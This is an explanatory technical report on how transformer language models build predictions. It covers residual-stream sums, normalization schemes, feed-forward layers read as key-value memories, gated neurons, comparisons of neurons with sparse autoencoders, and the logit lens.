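# How feed-forward layers and residual connections build a transformer's prediction

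## How a transformer adds up its prediction

A transformer is a type of neural network that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 for machine translation. Large language models have used modified versions of it ever since. A transformer language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The surrounding software picks one token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

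Between input and output, the model has a stack of layers (96 in OpenAI's GPT-3). Each layer consists of an attention sublayer followed by a feed-forward sublayer, also called an MLP, which this report calls a feed-forward layer. Each sublayer adds a vector to a running total, and the model computes its probabilities from the final total. Because the total is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each part contributed, or examine the total partway through the stack. The feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, have been harder to analyze than the attention sublayers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the running total its usual interpretation and its usual name, the residual stream, but reported little success in understanding the feed-forward layers.

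### One token position from input to output

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) studies prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", which a model should complete with "Italy". The model makes that prediction at the last token, "of".

The model first looks up "of" in the embedding matrix, a table with one learned vector for each vocabulary entry. This embedding is the first state of the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Each token position has its own residual stream. The number of components in the vector, called the model's width, is the same in every layer. The 32-layer Llama-type model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has a width of 4,096.

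The attention sublayer comes next and contains several heads. Each head at "of" compares a query vector from that position with a key vector from every position up to and including it. A softmax turns the comparison scores into weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions and applies a learned linear map to it. Information about the Colosseum can reach the last position only through attention, because no other part of the model moves information between positions. Standard code joins the results of all heads and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the outputs, so the attention contribution is itself a sum over heads.

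The feed-forward layer takes the updated vector at one position and computes a second vector of the same width from it, without using the vectors at other positions. In mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V4, a router selects a few of many feed-forward networks for each token, but together they still output a single vector.

After the last layer the model normalizes the residual stream once more, which brings it to a standard scale, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. The result is one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. With $h_L$ for the residual stream after the last of $L$ layers and $W_U$ for the unembedding, the logits $z$ and the probability $p_t$ of token $t$ are

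$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L), \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

The second formula is the softmax, which makes every score positive and divides each by the total. Every position goes through the same computation, but the attention heads can draw on the whole prompt only at "of", so the model predicts the next token from the logits there.

### The sum and its terms

Most current models normalize the input of each sublayer and leave the residual stream itself alone. Engineers call this pre-normalization, or pre-norm. LayerNorm, the older of the two common methods, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and many later models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give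 the pre-norm equations for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. With layers numbered from 1, they read

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1})),$$
$$m_l = \mathrm{FFN}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1} + a_l)),$$
$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l.$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_l$ the attention output and $m_l$ the feed-forward output of layer $l$. The last line holds for every layer, so one can substitute it into itself from the top of the stack down to the embedding:

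$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} a_l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l.$$

In a 32-layer model, the final vector is exactly the sum of 65 vectors (one embedding and two contributions from each layer). In a pre-norm model of GPT-3's depth, it is the sum of 193.

Elhage and colleagues built their account of the transformer on this identity. In their vocabulary, a sublayer "reads" from the residual stream when it applies its input weights to the stream and "writes" when it adds its output. The stream itself does no computing and only carries information between layers. A vector that layer 3 adds is still part of the total at layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it, so layers can communicate across any distance. They saw hints of such cancelling in some feed-forward neurons, whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights. These neurons may remove from the stream the pattern that activates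 them, so later layers may undo a large contribution made early in the stack.

Elhage and colleagues claim no novelty for the mathematics. Residual connections came from earlier work on image recognition, and a blogger writing as nostalgebraist had already applied the unembedding to intermediate states in 2020. The models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed had at most two layers and no feed-forward layers, and their analysis left out normalization and biases. This limits their findings about particular circuits but not the identity, which follows from the pre-norm equations for a model of any size.

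The identity can mislead in another way, because its terms depend on one another. Layer 2 computes its output from a vector that already contains the output of layer 1. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show the effect in a stripped-down model with two purely linear layers, $W_1$ and $W_2$. Its final vector is

$$x + W_1x + W_2x + W_2W_1x.$$

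Layer 2 contributes the last two terms, and the final term exists only because of layer 1's output. Suppose the width is one, with $x = 1$, $W_1 = 2$ and $W_2 = 3$. The embedding then contributes 1, layer 1 contributes 2, and layer 2 contributes 3 × (1 + 2) = 9, for a total of 12. Without layer 1, layer 2 would receive only the embedding and contribute 3, so the total would be 4, rather than the 10 we get by subtracting layer 1's contribution from 12. The contributions are correct for the run that produced them, but we can't infer the result of a different run from them alone. This is harder still in a real transformer, because attention weights and feed-forward activations respond nonlinearly to their input, so the second layer's output no longer splits into two separate terms.

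### Models without the plain sum

The 2017 transformer and BERT, Google's text encoder of 2018, normalize at a different point:

$$h'_l = \mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(h_{l-1})), \qquad h_l = \mathrm{Norm}(h'_l + \mathrm{FFN}_l(h'_l)).$$

In this post-norm arrangement, the normalization acts on the running total after every addition. In a 32-layer post-norm model, the embedding goes through 64 normalizations, while the last feed-forward contribution goes through one. Each normalization divides by a number that depends on everything in the stream at that point, then applies its own learned scale. One can still write the final vector as a combination of contributions, but each has its own multiplier, which changes from prompt to prompt. A pre-norm model normalizes the running total only once, after the last layer. This step acts on all the terms alike, though it still complicates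 dividing a logit among layers.

Training stability was the main argument for the switch. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a post-norm model on German–English translation with and without warm-up, a phase in which the learning rate starts very small and rises. With the common Adam optimizer, the model scored about 34 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, with warm-up and 8.45 without it. Xiong and colleagues traced the problem to large gradients near the output at the start of training, which they proved occur in a simplified single-head model. They also found that pre-norm models reach comparable results without warm-up. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) reports that post-norm usually beats pre-norm once training has converged, but Ferrando and colleagues observed in 2024 that modern models consistently normalize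 before each block.

A drawback of pre-norm is that each layer's share of the sum shrinks as depth grows, because every contribution has a weight of one and the total keeps growing (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026). Some large models from 2026 no longer use a plain sum. The 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 has a component named Attention Residuals that retrieves earlier outputs selectively instead of accumulating them uniformly, according to its announcement (Kimi, 2026). In the formula given in *Depth Memory* (2026), the input to each sublayer is a weighted sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs, with weights set by a softmax over depth. Two sublayers can weight the same earlier output differently, so the sublayers don't all share a single running vector. To save memory, developers often apply the learned weights only between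 blocks of layers and keep ordinary addition inside each block. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), one block spans four pairs of attention and feed-forward sublayers.

DeepSeek took a different route. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) the residual stream at each position consists of several parallel vectors, stacked in a matrix $X_l$, and the update is

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\,F_l(A_l X_l).$$

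The small matrix $A_l$ combines the parallel streams into one input for sublayer $F_l$, $C_l$ distributes the output back over them, and $B_l$ mixes the streams' existing contents. All three depend on the current token. DeepSeek found that an unrestricted version often became numerically unstable with many stacked layers, so it requires $B_l$ to have non-negative entries, with every row and column summing to one. Because the columns sum to one, the mixing leaves the total over all streams unchanged. That total is therefore still a running sum of sublayer outputs, each multiplied by a factor that varies with the input, although the individual streams cannot be described this simply.

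Little is known so far about how multi-stream transformers use their streams. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) called the internal mechanisms of these models unexplored and released an open model to study them. The plain sum is still standard, and *GHC* (2026) describes it as the backbone of modern large language models even though it proposes a replacement.

### Scores for any vector

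The unembedding matrix has one row for each vocabulary token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalized final vector. The multiplication works equally well on any other vector of the same width, such as the embedding, the residual stream after layer 10 or the output of one attention head. Each time the result is a complete list of scores, one per token. Matrix multiplication also distributes over addition, so the scores of the parts add up to the score of the whole. With the final normalization left out, as Ferrando and colleagues write it,

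$$W_U h_L = W_U h_0 + \sum_{l} W_U a_l + \sum_{l} W_U m_l.$$

The first term on the right is what the model would compute if it had no layers. Such a model would predict from the current token alone, and Elhage and colleagues note that it could at best reproduce how often each token follows that one in ordinary text. In full-sized models, this term often seems to account for pairs that general grammar would not predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

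For the Colosseum prompt, Chughtai and colleagues found that several parts of Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, contribute to the answer. Some heads raise the scores of things connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject of the sentence. Feed-forward layers also raise the scores of many answers that would fit the relation. Most of these parts would not get the answer right alone, but they all raise the score of "Italy", which ends up with the highest total.

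The scores are not always informative, even though one can always compute them. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings both use a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions. Layers can use the remaining dimensions to pass information to each other, so a vector that layer 5 writes for layer 9 to use may produce scores unrelated to the next word.

A single logit, too, says little when it stands alone. If a contribution adds 5 to the logit of every token, the factor $e^5$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax and cancels, and all probabilities stay as they were. Only differences count:

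$$\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = z_a - z_b.$$

A contribution that raises the logit of "Italy" by 2 relative to that of "Spain" multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 7.4, regardless of the other tokens. For this reason, many researchers report the logit difference between the right answer and a rival. Chughtai and colleagues object to relying on one rival and instead subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary. Their objection applies to earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who measured the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" for the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Any component that favours names in general raises both logits and cancels out of the difference, so the measurement misses the part of the computation that makes the answer a name.

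### Comparing predictions and intervening on them

To compare two complete predictions, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the vocabulary it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P_t \log\frac{P_t}{Q_t}.$$

It is zero when the two give every token the same probability and grows large when $Q$ gives little probability to tokens that are likely under $P$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the value.

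Ablation means removing a component, or replacing its output with an uninformative average, and observing how the prediction changes. Csordás and colleagues do both. In one experiment, they skip a layer by passing its input on unchanged and let all later layers recompute. In another, they overwrite the residual stream at one position with its average over many examples, which erases the information specific to that token.

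Activation patching inserts a vector from one run of the model into the same place in another run, usually on a different prompt, so any change in the prediction must come from that vector. Chughtai and colleagues applied it to the heads that raise the scores of many countries at once. Patching the strongest of these heads did not reduce performance on average, which they took as evidence that the heads' outputs do not meaningfully depend on the subject of the sentence.

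## Feed-forward layers as sums of stored vectors

Each feed-forward layer adds one vector to the residual stream, and that vector is itself a sum with one term per neuron. Each neuron's term is a multiple of a single vector that is fixed after training, so researchers can examine these vectors directly in the weights. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) interprets the layer as a memory in which each neuron detects a pattern in the preceding text and adds a vector that favours the tokens likely to come next. The algebra is exact, but the claims about patterns and next tokens are empirical, and the evidence only partly supports them.

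### From two matrices to a sum over neurons

The feed-forward layer of GPT-2 and other early models consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function $f$ between them. Let $x$ be the normalized residual stream at one position. The first matrix has one row $k_i$ for each neuron, the neuron's key. The layer takes the dot product of $x$ with every key and applies $f$ to each result separately, which gives the neuron's activation or coefficient, $c_i$. If $f$ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, a neuron stays inactive unless its key points at least partly in the direction of the input. The second matrix holds one value vector $v_i$ per neuron, as wide as the residual stream. The layer multiplies each value vector by its coefficient and adds up the results. Without bias terms,

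$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} c_i\,v_i, \qquad c_i = f(k_i \cdot x),$$

where $d_m$ is the number of neurons, often four times the model's width.

The terms "key" and "value" come from memory networks of 2015, which compare an input with a set of keys and return a weighted average of the matching values. Those networks use a softmax, so the weights sum to one and raising one lowers the others. A feed-forward layer has no such constraint, so any number of neurons can be strongly active at once. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, write attention heads in the same form, with the softmax as $f$ and source positions in place of neurons. However, an attention head computes its values from the residual stream for each prompt, while the value vectors of a feed-forward layer are parameters and stay the same across prompts.

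### What one neuron does to the token scores

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, gave the name sub-update to the weighted vector $c_i v_i$ and worked out its effect on the prediction. Let $h$ be the residual stream before the feed-forward layer writes to it, and $u_t$ the row of the unembedding that belongs to token $t$. If we leave out the final normalization, the unnormalized probability of $t$ is $e^{u_t \cdot h}$. Adding one sub-update turns it into

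$$e^{u_t \cdot (h + c_i v_i)} = e^{u_t \cdot h} \cdot e^{c_i\,(u_t \cdot v_i)}.$$

The sub-update therefore multiplies each token's unnormalized probability by a token-specific factor, whose exponent is the product of a static score $u_t \cdot v_i$ and a coefficient $c_i$. The static score depends only on the weights, so one can compute it for the whole vocabulary without running the model. The coefficient depends on the input but is the same for every token in the vocabulary.

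Suppose a value vector has a static score of 0.5 for "tea" and −0.25 for "car". On a prompt where the coefficient is 4, the neuron multiplies the unnormalized probability of "tea" by $e^2$, about 7.4, and that of "car" by $e^{-1}$, about 0.37. On a prompt where the coefficient is 0, both factors are 1. The size of a positive coefficient changes the strength of the effect but not the order in which the value vector ranks the tokens, so researchers can describe a neuron by its top-ranked tokens.

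A token becomes more probable only if its factor exceeds the average factor, weighted by the current probabilities. A factor above 1 isn't enough, because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Geva and colleagues write that a positive product $c_i\,(u_t \cdot v_i)$ raises the token's probability, which isn't always true. Their derivation also applies the output layer's matrix to vectors from any depth, which assumes that early layers represent tokens the same way the last layer does.

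### Gated layers

Most recent models replace the single key with two input vectors. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3 use a design named SwiGLU and Gemma 2 a close relative, GeGLU, according to *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025). In a SwiGLU layer, the coefficient is

$$c_i = \mathrm{Swish}(w^{\mathrm{gate}}_i \cdot x)\,(w^{\mathrm{up}}_i \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

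The output is still $\sum_i c_i v_i$, so value vectors, static scores and sub-updates carry over unchanged. The definition of a key changes, however, and papers differ on which vectors they call keys. *MemoryLLM* (2026) takes the keys from the up-projection and treats the gate as a learned reweighting of them. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) takes them from the projection that passes through Swish.

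A ReLU neuron can only add its value vector, because ReLU never returns a negative number. A gated neuron can also subtract it, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. With a Swish gate, a gate projection of 3 and an up-projection of 2 give a coefficient of about 5.7. If the up-projection is −2, the coefficient is about −5.7, and the tokens at the bottom of the neuron's ranking gain the most. Swish also returns small negative values for slightly negative inputs, so a gate projection of −1 and an up-projection of 2 give a coefficient of about −0.5. A list of top-ranked tokens therefore shows only what a gated neuron promotes when its coefficient is positive.

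For strong activations, the two input vectors again reduce to one direction per sign. Swish is close to the identity for large positive inputs, so the coefficient is roughly the product of the two projections, $g$ and $u$, and

$$g\,u = \tfrac14\left[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\right].$$

A strong positive coefficient thus requires an input along the sum of the gate and up vectors, and a strong negative one requires an input along their difference. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) therefore count every gated neuron as two units with opposite value vectors. Gerstner and Schütze examined 12 models and found many neurons whose gate and up vectors are nearly perpendicular but seem to represent the same concept. They call this double checking because the neuron responds strongly only if the input passes both checks.

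### Patterns that activate a key

The first tests of the memory reading used an ungated model that is tiny by current standards. It has 16 layers and 247 million parameters, and was trained on WikiText-103, about 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each layer has 4,096 ReLU neurons, which makes 65,536 keys in total. Geva and colleagues sampled ten keys per layer, 160 altogether. They computed each key's coefficient for every sentence prefix in the training data and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients. Graduate students in natural language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25, with one student assigned to each key.

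The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and 65–80% of the prefixes fitted some pattern. A key in the first layer responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes", while one in layer 16 responded to prefixes about television shows that had no wording in common. Patterns that depend on particular words dominated layers 1 to 9, and patterns based on topic or meaning became more frequent from layer 10 upward. A separate test with 1,600 keys gave a consistent result. Removing the last token of a prefix changed the coefficient more than removing the first, but removing the last token had less effect in the upper layers.

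The average of 3.6 patterns per key includes patterns that overlap in meaning. For one key in layer 5, the two patterns were "ends with the word 'press'" and "related to the press or news", and several prefixes fitted both. The threshold was also low, since a pattern counted if it appeared in just three of a key's top 25 prefixes. Geva and colleagues argued that three matches would be unlikely among randomly drawn sentences. But similar texts produce similar vectors inside a model, so the 25 prefixes closest to a random direction might also share a pattern, and the study did not test this.

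### From patterns to next tokens

If a feed-forward layer stores continuations of patterns, each neuron's value vector should favour the tokens that follow the text its key detects. To test this, Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the output embedding matrix and compared the highest-scoring token with the token that followed the prefix that most strongly activated the key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The match rate rose from layer 11 and reached 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a token picked at random from the vocabulary of about 268,000.

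Even where agreement was highest, at 3.5%, only about 143 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer passed the test. That rate is thousands of times the chance level, but chance is a weak comparison because it gives rare and common tokens the same probability. A value vector that ranked "the" first would match far more often than a random pick without storing anything specific to its key.

One defence of the memory reading is that the test was very strict. A key that detects times of day, such as "between 3 pm and 7", leaves many continuations open, yet the neuron's top token had to match the one that followed in a single example. On a more lenient measure, the rank of the actual next token in the value vector's list, the upper layers did better than the lower ones. Geva and colleagues also examined the 100 value vectors that gave the highest probability to their top token, 97 of which were in layers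 11 to 16. Even among these, only 46 had a top token that followed at least one of the key's 50 strongest prefixes, and the other 54 had no match. Match rates varied widely among the 46. A value vector that favoured "part" was right for 92% of the prefixes (such as "owing in large part"), while one that favoured "jail" was right for two of the 50, or 4%.

We think the experiment shows that some upper-layer neurons link a pattern to its continuation, but not that most neurons do. It provides little evidence either way about the lower layers, because their value vectors may represent tokens in a form that the output matrix cannot decode.

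A layer's output also usually combines many neurons. On 4,000 prefixes from text outside the training data, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active, or roughly 400 to 2,000 at a time. In every layer, the top token of the summed output was not the top token of any value vector in at least 68% of the examples. This can happen because a token with moderate scores from many vectors can have the highest total. If one value vector gives scores of 3, 2 and 0 to tokens A, B and C, and another gives 0, 2 and 3, the totals are 3, 4 and 3, so B ranks first in the sum although neither vector ranks it first.

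So looking up a single memory and returning its content is a poor description of what a feed-forward layer typically does. The description fits better when the text is very predictable. When some value vector's top prediction matched the layer's, the target was a common function word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of examples, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggested that the model may store very common patterns in individual neurons.

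### Concepts in the value vectors

The 2022 study by Geva and colleagues tested whether the tokens that score highest for a value vector belong together, a weaker requirement than predicting the exact next token. Annotators, again graduate students, saw a vector's 30 highest-scoring tokens and looked for any concept shared by at least four of those tokens. They labelled ten value vectors per layer from the Wikipedia model, now called WikiLM, and from the 12-layer version of GPT-2. For comparison, they also labelled random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones, and complete outputs of feed-forward layers.

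| Share of top tokens that fitted a concept | WikiLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole outputs, without function words and punctuation | 19.7% | 11.8% |
| Whole outputs, with function words and punctuation | 39.4% | 46% |

One GPT-2 vector ranked "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top, and another ranked "which", "whose", "whom" and "where" there. Such concepts appeared in all layers, including those where the earlier study had found no agreement between values and next tokens. Value vectors had an average of 1.5 concepts each in WikiLM and 1.1 in GPT-2.

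The random vectors matter because people can find patterns in noise. In WikiLM, the annotators found no semantic or syntactic concepts in the random vectors, so the 22.7% consisted of names, which make up much of that model's vocabulary. In GPT-2, semantic concepts covered 24.9% of the top tokens of real value vectors and 4% of the top tokens of random ones, a clearer difference than in the totals.

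The whole outputs were harder to interpret than their parts, and much of what the annotators could label in them was function words and punctuation. We would expect this if each output mixes hundreds of value vectors with different topics. An analyst who looks only at a layer's total output will therefore miss concepts that its neurons contribute.

Annotators saw only lists of tokens, not text in which the neuron had been active. They spent 8.5 minutes per vector on average and had to deal with rare words, words with several meanings and word fragments. Some patterns required special knowledge, such as a list of villages near European rivers. Geva and colleagues concluded that they had undercounted the concepts. This is plausible, but even with more careful labelling, we couldn't tell from a label such as "drinks", which only summarizes a list of tokens, whether the neuron is active in sentences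 about drinks or whether its contribution there is large enough to matter.

### Neurons with several meanings

A value vector can also combine several concepts, and a list of top tokens shows only the strongest. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva tried to separate these concepts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026). Their method relies on kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and most score near the average. In two older models, neurons that other researchers had linked to a single concept had unusually high kurtosis. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than about 90% of randomly chosen neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

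The method starts from one of a neuron's weight vectors and searches for a nearby direction with higher kurtosis. It then masks the tokens that stand out in that direction and searches again, 50 times in total. The search selects for sharply peaked token lists, so readable lists alone would be weak evidence, and Avrahamy and colleagues also tested the directions against the neurons' behaviour. A language model wrote a description of each direction, then 40 sentences that matched it and 40 that did not. A direction passed if the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others.

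Directions from the gate vectors scored 0.46 to 0.71 on this test, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.17 to 0.25 for a random baseline. A simpler procedure that repeatedly read off and masked the top tokens of a weight vector did no better than chance on Gemma 2. So a neuron's weights contain information about when it fires that can be expressed in vocabulary tokens, but plain token lists recover little of it. The better method also failed for many directions, most often in Gemma.

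### Neurons against learned features

Because single neurons often respond to several meanings, many researchers stopped analyzing them and trained separate networks to find units with clearer meanings. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder imitates a whole feed-forward layer with a wider network in which only a few units are active at a time. Ye and colleagues tested whether these features are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. They used SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. In one benchmark, a language model describes the texts that activate a feature, then predicts whether new texts will activate it. A perfect score is 1.

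| Prediction score, middle layer | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Only the 10 most active neurons per token | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Randomly initialized model | 0.679 | 0.656 |

The autoencoders did better, but most of their advantage disappeared when Ye and colleagues ignored weak activations. On other benchmarks, the neurons detected given concepts about as well as the autoencoders did and split simple concepts over several features less often. The autoencoders were better at separating correlated concepts such as gender and profession, although Ye and colleagues considered those scores highly unstable.

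In the last row of the table, neurons in an untrained model scored only 0.031 below Gemma's trained neurons. Much of the score therefore reflects regularities in text that almost any unit picks up, which weakens the case for both sides. Near-equality on this benchmark is weak evidence that neurons are interpretable. The ten most active neurons, whose contribution is the easiest part of the layer's output to describe, also reproduced only 16% of the variance in that output in Gemma and 24% in Llama.

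Neurons and autoencoder features both did worse in a human check. One of the paper's authors judged 50 units of each kind from Gemma-2-2B by reading the ten texts that activated each unit most, without knowing where the unit came from. The judge found no clear pattern for 36 of the 50 neurons, 35 of the 50 autoencoder features and 23 of the 50 transcoder features. In 2020, annotators had found a pattern for every key. The two results are hard to compare because the studies used different models and texts, and the earlier one counted a pattern if it appeared in just three of 25 prefixes. Still, they suggest that this lenient threshold explains much of the 2020 success rate.

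Shabalin and Piotrowski made a similar comparison with newer models, mainly Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. They found that neurons had about as consistent a meaning as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but clearly more mixed meanings across the full range of activation. This also limits the 2020 result, which rests on the 25 prefixes that activated each key most strongly, out of a training set of 100 million tokens.

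Individual neurons rarely isolate some kinds of content, such as specific two-word phrases. One test took 1,500 such phrases, selected the best-matching unit for each, and checked whether the text that activated that unit most contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the phrases with transcoder features and for almost none with neurons. A layer may still represent a phrase through several neurons together. When Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red", for example, three neurons with mixed meanings were active in layer 22, and transcoder features that combined two to four neurons represented "red" more cleanly.

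Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are copies of neurons, meaning that a feature's input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies accounted for 58% to 83% of feature activations, but in early layers there were few copies. Features without a matching neuron were less likely to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start, so some of them may be products of the training procedure. Ye and colleagues had reported that only 3.2% of transcoder features aligned with a neuron, but they used a stricter threshold, looked at a middle layer and counted each feature once, regardless of how often it was active.

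Interventions support neurons as units of analysis better than labels do. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many units Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They kept a chosen set of units, replaced all others with their average activation and measured the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms. About 200 neurons preserved almost the whole difference, similar to the number of autoencoder features needed. They needed about 100 times as many units when they used the individual components of the feed-forward outputs instead of neuron activations.

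Arora and colleagues attribute this gap to the nonlinearity, which gives neurons a special status by acting on each one separately. The components of the output vector lack that status because the second matrix mixes all the value vectors together. This agrees with the 2022 annotation study, in which individual value vectors were easier to interpret than their sum. The result justifies splitting a feed-forward layer into neurons, but it doesn't show that each neuron stores a pattern and its continuation, since a small set of neurons can control a verb's form without any of them doing so.

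Most of the evidence on newer models comes from dense ones, in which every token passes through the same feed-forward network. Mixture-of-experts models have many more neurons, which leaves more room for specialized ones. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a matching neuron for 20.1% of the two-word phrases. That is far more than in any dense model they tested, but well below the 75.6% match rate for transcoder features in their main comparison.

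## The logit lens: reading a prediction from an intermediate layer

The token lists for value vectors come from the weights alone, so they are the same for every prompt. To follow the prediction on a particular prompt, researchers apply the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer. This technique, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, is called the logit lens. It requires no training, so it takes little compute to run on any open model, but it assumes that intermediate layers represent tokens the way the last layer does. That assumption worked fairly well for GPT-2 and much less well for several later models.

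### The formula and one prompt

At layer $l$, the logit lens gives the distribution

$$q_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\big),$$

where Norm is the model's final normalization, which normally acts only on $h_L$. After the last layer, the formula is the same as the one for the model's real output $p$, so $q_L = p$. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of prompts that forbid a model to use a certain word, checks this equality on every prompt. The check would expose a vector that the software had normalized twice or not at all.

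Papers differ in how they treat the normalization. nostalgebraist standardized the vectors but skipped the learned scale and shift, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula without normalization. Dividing a vector by its size changes the tokens' probabilities but not their ranking. If two tokens score 6 and 3, the first is about 20 times as likely as the second. Dividing the vector by 3 reduces the scores to 2 and 1, which makes the first token only about 2.7 times as likely. The learned scale multiplies each entry of the vector by a separate factor, so leaving it out can also change the ranking.

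One of nostalgebraist's examples used the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, a width of 1,600 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The input text includes the words "when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter", followed by a second sentence that begins "Other times, when people say". The next token should be "plasma" again. Running the model once and storing the residual stream at the last "say" after each layer gives 48 vectors of 1,600 numbers. Decoding each vector with the logit lens gives a distribution over the vocabulary. One can then look up the rank and probability of the final distribution's top token, "plasma", in the 47 earlier distributions.

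GPT-2 did predict "plasma", but the word ranked far down the readout until the very last layers, where it reached the top. This surprised nostalgebraist, since the repetition is obvious in the text and a model could simply continue it.

Rank and probability describe a single token, whereas the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_l)$ compares the whole intermediate distribution with the final one. Suppose the final output gives "plasma" a probability of 0.8 and a middle layer's readout gives it 0.001. The divergence at that layer is then at least 7.2 bits, however the two distributions divide the remaining probability. The divergence is zero at the last layer by construction, so only its values at earlier layers are informative.

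These measures all compare a layer with the model's final prediction, which can be wrong. For example, the text "model with 175" in the abstract of the GPT-3 paper is followed by "billion", but GPT-2's intermediate readouts favoured "million" and its final output was a comma.

### What the lens showed in GPT-2

In the passages nostalgebraist displayed, the readouts usually moved toward the final output over the layers. Some of the earliest were nonsense, such as "Garland", and others were simple guesses with the right part of speech or style. After "an aut", for instance, an early readout was "oreceptor", which changed to the correct "oregressive" in later layers. By the middle layers, the model's final top token usually already ranked near the top. When a text repeated itself many times, however, only readouts from the upper half of the network continued the pattern.

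GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so before the first layer, a token's embedding decodes to almost exactly that token. After one layer, the readout no longer resembled the input token and was already closer to the final output. From there it changed smoothly. nostalgebraist first took this to mean that the model immediately converts its input into a prediction and then refines it.

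When nostalgebraist, at the suggestion of commenters, measured the KL divergence from the input instead of the output, the jump after the first layer remained but was much smaller. Part of the original contrast came from the measure, because the decoded embedding puts nearly all its probability on one token and leaves almost none for the tokens that are likely in the final output. In later layers, the input token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high among 50,257 tokens. The first "plasma" in the example kept an especially high rank. Since the model copied the word at the end, some form of it must have remained available at an earlier position, even where the lens did not rank it first.

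These observations come from heatmaps of only a few passages, so they show that the readouts can make sense, but not how often they do.

### Why an untrained readout can work

nostalgebraist noted that nothing about a network's task guarantees readable intermediate states. One can imagine a network that computes exactly what GPT-2 does but rotates its vectors at every layer and takes the rotation into account in the next. Its outputs would be identical, and the lens would return nonsense until the end.

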